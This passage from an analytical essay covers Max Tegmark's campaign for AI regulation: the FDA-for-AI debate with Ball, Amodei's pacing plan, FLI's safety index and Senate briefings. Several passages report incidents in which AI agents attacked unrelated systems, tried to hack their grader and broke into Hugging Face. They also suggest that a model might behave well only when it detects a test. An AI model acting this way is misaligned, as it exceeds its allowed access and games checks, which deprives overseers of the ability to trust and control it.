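| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence before scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Not specified |
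| "FDA for AI" | Releasing a system, or developing a very dangerous one, before showing that it is safe enough | Independent experts at a regulator | Experts would review the company's evidence; secret development would need inspections |
| Amodei's plan | Training, using or releasing models that pose an unacceptable risk | Government, with licensed testers | Mandatory tests, and outside evaluators inside each company |

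Tegmark often illustrates the FDA model with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He told Ball that it left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. It actually harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide and very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. The true story supports his argument better than his version does, because a regulator stopped a harmful product by asking for evidence the company didn't have.

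### What his critics say

Ball's main complaint about the Statement was that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, which would also cover systems people want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be particularly dangerous. Tegmark replied that a law could instead list unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the American government, and leave companies to show that their systems would not cause them.

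Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check things like the chemistry of the turbine blades rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash, and a general-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent to those checks. Tegmark said a failure rate would be enough, as it is for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Engineers can run an engine for thousands of hours, but they can't lose control of a superintelligence thousands of times to see how often it happens. Ball is right that the analogy fails here, but Tegmark's rule still works because a company that cannot calculate the risk does not get approval.

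Ball also worried that unions and threatened industries might use a regulator's power to block a model that was safe but put people out of work. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the government. Ball said he would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not fear the outcome. The two were close on that narrow question. Ball fairly noted at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. An FDA for AI could approve a superintelligence on the evidence of a few experts, whereas the Statement also requires the public's support.

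Other critics reject approval before release altogether. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, asked why the government should regulate AI that way. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds the legal objection that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance. That objection probably matters more for rules on what a chatbot may tell people than for rules on keeping it under control. Tegmark answers arguments like Stoica's by saying that society already restricts some capabilities in advance. His example is that he may not experiment with plutonium in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be, because even one mistake would be unacceptable.

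Software is much harder to track than plutonium, however. Chips are a physical bottleneck for now, but better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer of them, so inspectors might eventually have to watch the research itself. Ball fears tyranny more than losing to China, and he thinks licensing makes tyranny more likely.

Laboratories might instead build a superintelligence, or large parts of one, in a sealed setting and test it there. Ball argued that speculation cannot establish whether it is safe, and that a ban would leave the research to one approved group, perhaps a global cartel. Tegmark compared research on self-improving AI to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which scientists may do only in special facilities and with prior approval, so his comparison leaves room for some contained research. But such testing depends on the containment holding, and recent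 incidents are not encouraging. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that in 2026 attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He adds that less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. A superintelligence would be harder to contain, and it might behave well only because it detected the test.

But researchers learned this from models much stronger than GPT-4. If laboratories had stopped at GPT-4 for good, which Tegmark did not ask for, alignment researchers would know less today.

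A rival might also defect. Tegmark told Ball that there are two separate races. He said countries can win the race for economic and military dominance with controllable tools, and should stay out of the race to release an uncontrollable superintelligence. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the same chips and general-purpose models serve both. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, who signed the Statement, conceded in the episode *Superintelligence* that a ban by one country alone carries competitive risks that are hard to dismiss. He also pointed out that the head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese laboratory, had signed the Statement.

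Some people accept that control might fail but worry more about permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark replies that this worry gives nobody a reason to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. Each side could keep improving its tools, and nuclear deterrence would continue. His argument works if AGI would almost certainly escape control. But someone who thinks it might well stay under control, and who expects a dictatorship to build it, still has a reason to build it first.

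Delay would lead to more deaths if superintelligence would cure diseases sooner than tools would. Tegmark has never estimated how many people might die during a two-decade wait. Ball added that regulation tends to preserve old assumptions. For example, the FDA's large trials measure a drug's average effect, so they are poorly suited to treatments tailored to one patient. Ball would rather let courts award damages and write standards from experience, though he admitted that lawsuits don't help if everyone is dead.

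The underlying disagreement is about evidence. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) objected that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen. Ball said that nobody had shown persuasively how AI would cause extinction, and put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at about 0.01%. He also thought that people who sit around listing risks overlook how well society adapts.

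Tegmark backed his own figure of over 90% by citing his MIT paper on the Compton constant, which he said found a 92% failure rate in its most optimistic scenario. That overstates the paper, in which the most favourable experiment succeeded about half the time. His argument is stronger when he says that the makers of thalidomide did not know it was harmful either, and that whoever wants to release a product should bear the burden of proof. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents ignored their instructions, also make the danger less imaginary than it seemed to Quillette, though they fall far short of AI taking over the world.

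### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark since 2024. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the OpenAI incident had alarmed him. On 30 November he proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

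Anthropic has started on its own with a 14-day wait and has postponed training its next model from November to January. According to Parekh, it is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

Tegmark and Amodei now agree on much. Both want mandatory testing by outsiders and a government that can stop a dangerous system before anyone sells it. Both think letting AI build its successors without people involved would be dangerous. Amodei even wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

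Tegmark and Amodei still disagree about whether development should continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He would stop if he came to believe that they couldn't. His plan lets development continue unless the government finds an unacceptable risk or a model's safeguards fall behind its capabilities, while Tegmark's bars anyone from developing superintelligence until its makers have shown that they can control it. Amodei has dropped the entente's call to scale quickly, but he still wants to keep chips from China. Tegmark expects China to restrain itself once it understands the danger.

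They also differ on how long safety will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk, while Tegmark was willing in 2024 to wait decades. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop. Lifland, who also wants a pause, estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days between models would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. If that is right, the waiting period would have to be much longer, or the plan's other limits much stricter, to gain even the year or two Amodei wants.

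## How he takes the case to the public and to Congress

Tegmark's proposals and Amodei's plan both need laws. Tegmark doesn't expect companies to stop racing on their own, so he tries to win over voters who can put pressure on lawmakers, and talks to lawmakers directly. Meanwhile, FLI publicly grades AI companies to discourage carelessness until there is a law.

### Interviews and debates

Many people hear Tegmark at length on podcasts. In April 2023, three weeks after FLI published the pause letter, he talked to the podcaster Lex Fridman for nearly three hours. The format suits him because his argument has several steps, and the conclusion sounds outlandish to anyone who has missed one. But hosts seldom argue back much, and download figures don't show whether he persuaded anyone.

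The Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 is a better test, because the audience voted before and after. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun repeated his argument that engineers would keep superhuman machines under control. Mitchell thought such machines were far off and that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

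Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Tegmark's side, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a swing of three percentage points against him. The team that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although the swing would leave about 64% of the audience on Tegmark's side.

The swing is weak evidence. The voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so the people who answered may not have been typical of the audience. An early count put the swing at six points. Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from the swing, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Still, the audience was sympathetic to Tegmark and Bengio and called itself open-minded, and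 there is no sign that they won over any more of it.

Tegmark kept asking his opponents how probable they thought a catastrophe was. The question fits his argument that even a small probability of extinction would justify precautions. But Mitchell regarded the scenario as speculation, so asking her for a number didn't address why she disagreed.

### Grading the companies

FLI published the first AI Safety Index in 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. In a two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) explains that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it wants to create "reputational pressure" in the other direction. When the first edition came out, Tegmark described the purpose more gently, telling IEEE Spectrum that it was "not to shame anybody", according to a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum. But an index that gives this many Fs does shame people, and it could hardly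 create reputational pressure otherwise.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection and military use. They took most of the evidence from public documents and surveyed the companies to fill some of the gaps. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

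| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

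"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for keeping very powerful AI under control and its research on the problem. It has only four indicators but counts for as much as information sharing, which has ten. Anthropic's grades in the other areas average about 2.8, a B-. Someone who thinks loss of control is far-fetched will therefore find the overall grades too harsh, while Tegmark would presumably say this area should count for more. He told Fortune that the previous edition's reviewers found it "jarring" that companies aiming for superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

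A company can fairly object that it is being graded by an organisation that wants to stop its main project. The index's indicators include whether the company endorsed FLI's own Statement on Superintelligence and whether it answered FLI's survey. When the summer 2025 edition came out, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *The Guardian* that it left out some of the company's safety work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions customers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

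FLI answers that independent experts do the grading, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also admits that it relies on what companies disclose, cannot check their claims, and may mistake secrecy for bad practice. But FLI picks the indicators, the evidence and the experts, and some of the experts have ties to it. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, and Stuart Russell has led the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, both of which FLI has funded. These ties don't show that either of them graded unfairly, and Russell would be an obvious choice for any such panel. Still, FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers with ties to it graded more harshly than the rest.

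The ranking is more convincing than the exact grades. A company that publishes its safety tests, lets outsiders repeat them and protects whistleblowers is probably more careful than one that does none of this, whatever one thinks of superintelligence.

There is little sign so far that the grades change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and several competitors updated their frameworks too. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. xAI had answered FLI's earlier surveys but did not answer this one. Tegmark said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

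### In front of senators

Tegmark's two best-known Senate appearances were a forum and a private briefing, where senators invite speakers to inform them and speakers don't have to answer questions. Neither was a congressional hearing, in which a committee questions witnesses on the record, usually in public and sometimes under oath. Even so, people often write that Tegmark has testified to the Senate, and FLI itself calls his 2023 statement "testimony".

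The forum was one of the AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised with three other senators in autumn 2023. Tegmark attended the second, on 24 October, which was about innovation. The other guests included the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the most outspoken opponents of AI regulation. The organisers asked participants for written statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Bourgon, who runs a research institute that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, attended the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios".

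Tegmark (2023) adapted his case to the subject in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, arguing that regulation protects innovation. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Engineers at the company that made the faulty mechanism had known about the flaw but failed to tell its customers. After the accident, he wrote, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. Hanson had argued the opposite, that too much precaution had ruined nuclear power. The two accounts are compatible, because an accident can frighten a country into excessive precaution, but Tegmark's shows why an industry might want rules before an accident happens.

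He asked Congress for five things:

- independent audits and licences for powerful systems, with the developer having to prove that a system is suitable for release
- cybersecurity standards, and registration of large purchases of computing power and large training runs
- a federal authority for general-purpose AI
- liability for developers whose systems cause harm
- more money for safety research

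This already covered most of the "FDA for AI" he now asks for. Registering chips and training runs also partly addresses the complaint that nobody could enforce a ban.

The statement's definitions are a weak point. Tegmark divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and "uncontrollable" systems, and he defined superintelligence as part of the last group. Senators who accepted these definitions had already accepted his conclusion. The definitions also don't fit his own research on controlling superintelligence.

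Tegmark said afterwards that he had tried to bring up superintelligence but that another speaker advised against discussing it there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. He also told the newspaper that superintelligence could arrive within three years. That period ended in October 2026 and nobody has announced a superintelligence, although AI has come much closer to it than most of the people in that room probably expected.

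In May 2024 Schumer's group published a roadmap listing topics for Senate committees to work on. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) welcomed it for recognising the risks of AGI but complained that the United States was far behind Europe. Congress did not follow it with the licensing system he had asked for.

By 2026 Tegmark had an ally in Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, who wanted to talk about superintelligence. On 29 April Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol with Tegmark and researchers from Canada and China, who warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was livestreamed. Two of the other speakers, David Krueger and Zeng Yi, are reviewers for FLI's index.

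Sanders then called a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Some news outlets, including the left-wing site Common Dreams, called it a hearing. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, described the plan as an hour with three speakers and nobody from an AI company. The speakers were Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. She was arguably the most useful of the three for a sceptical senator, because she could describe an incident that had already happened.

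The briefing went ahead in private, so the public record does not show which senators came or whether anyone changed their mind. A few days later, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, and he again asked for an FDA for AI (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

### Sanders, Bannon and the polls

Tegmark wants opposition to superintelligence to be nonpartisan. Besides Sanders, his allies include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist and now a far-right broadcaster. Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as did Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. In May 2026, FLI also published a guide to the pope's encyclical on AI.

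In March 2026 Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Tegmark helped to organise. The declaration repeats the Statement's demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence and adds demands for off-switches for powerful systems, legal accountability for AI companies, and testing before release, particularly of chatbots for children. These additions give people a reason to sign even if they have never worried about extinction.

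The coalition agrees on what it opposes but may find it harder to agree on what it wants instead, because Tegmark wants a strong new federal regulator and Bannon once promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state".

Tegmark says the public is on his side. He told TIME in August 2026 that there was "vast support" from left to right for AI that cures cancer and gives people useful tools, and "massive opposition" to AI that people can't control, that romances children or that teaches terrorists to make bioweapons. Both claims are almost certainly true, but hardly anyone favours AI that helps terrorists, so pollsters learn more by asking people what they would give up.

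FLI paid for a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Tegmark later told TechCrunch that 95% of Americans opposed an unregulated race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this by subtracting 5 from 100, which counts everybody who was unsure as an opponent. The 64% is the better figure, although "proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to when the question doesn't mention competition with China or delays to new cures.

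A Gallup poll of 3,128 adults from spring 2025 is harder to dismiss. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that wants America to stay ahead of China, so the group had no obvious reason to want this answer. But the question did not mention a ban.

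So "vast support" fairly describes American opinion on regulating AI. A smaller majority also appears to support banning superintelligence, but more of the evidence for that comes from polls that advocates paid for. Neither poll shows how many people would change their vote over the issue.

### How much he has changed

In the same interview, Tegmark said he had seen American policymaking shift more in the past three months than in the past decade. According to FLI's index, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security, and later restricted an OpenAI model. This was a drastic step for a government that had mostly left AI companies alone. But the index also describes a much more direct cause than FLI's campaigning: Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software.

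Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, before the three months he was talking about.

Congress has been slower. In early September, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, contrasted a run of alarming incidents with the Senate's recess, which ran until the 14th. The Senate briefly sped up when its members returned. Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, were working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected it as early as the following week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

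By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The same day, Trump announced an agreement for the leading companies to "self-police", according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation. This was nearly the opposite of what Tegmark had asked for 13 days earlier. Amodei was still asking for a federal law on 30 November.

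Tegmark's influence is easiest to see in a bill to ban superintelligence, though it has little chance of passing. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced the bill at the start of September, and breaking the ban would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). FLI had made a ban its main public demand less than a year before, and Sanders had appeared publicly with Tegmark in April. The September briefing came after the announcement, so it can't have inspired the bill.

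Other people and events probably did more to get Congress's attention. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed that attention to autonomous cyberattacks. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that executives were also asking for regulation by mid-September, but even that didn't hurry Congress. Tegmark mostly contributed by having a proposal and allies in both parties ready when the incidents happened. After the midterms, FLI announced that "the pro-human movement is winning", but voters had plenty of other reasons to choose the senators they did.

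Some critics think Tegmark has already had too much influence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that a few rich donors fund a network of organisations that spread fear of extinction, test which messages frighten people most and present the result as public concern. She is right that the campaign is organised and well funded. FLI also paid for the poll Tegmark relies on most, which is a good reason to check his numbers but doesn't affect whether people could control a superintelligence. FLI's money also helps explain why senators hear from Tegmark in particular, but they had a more obvious reason to want a briefing in September, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.
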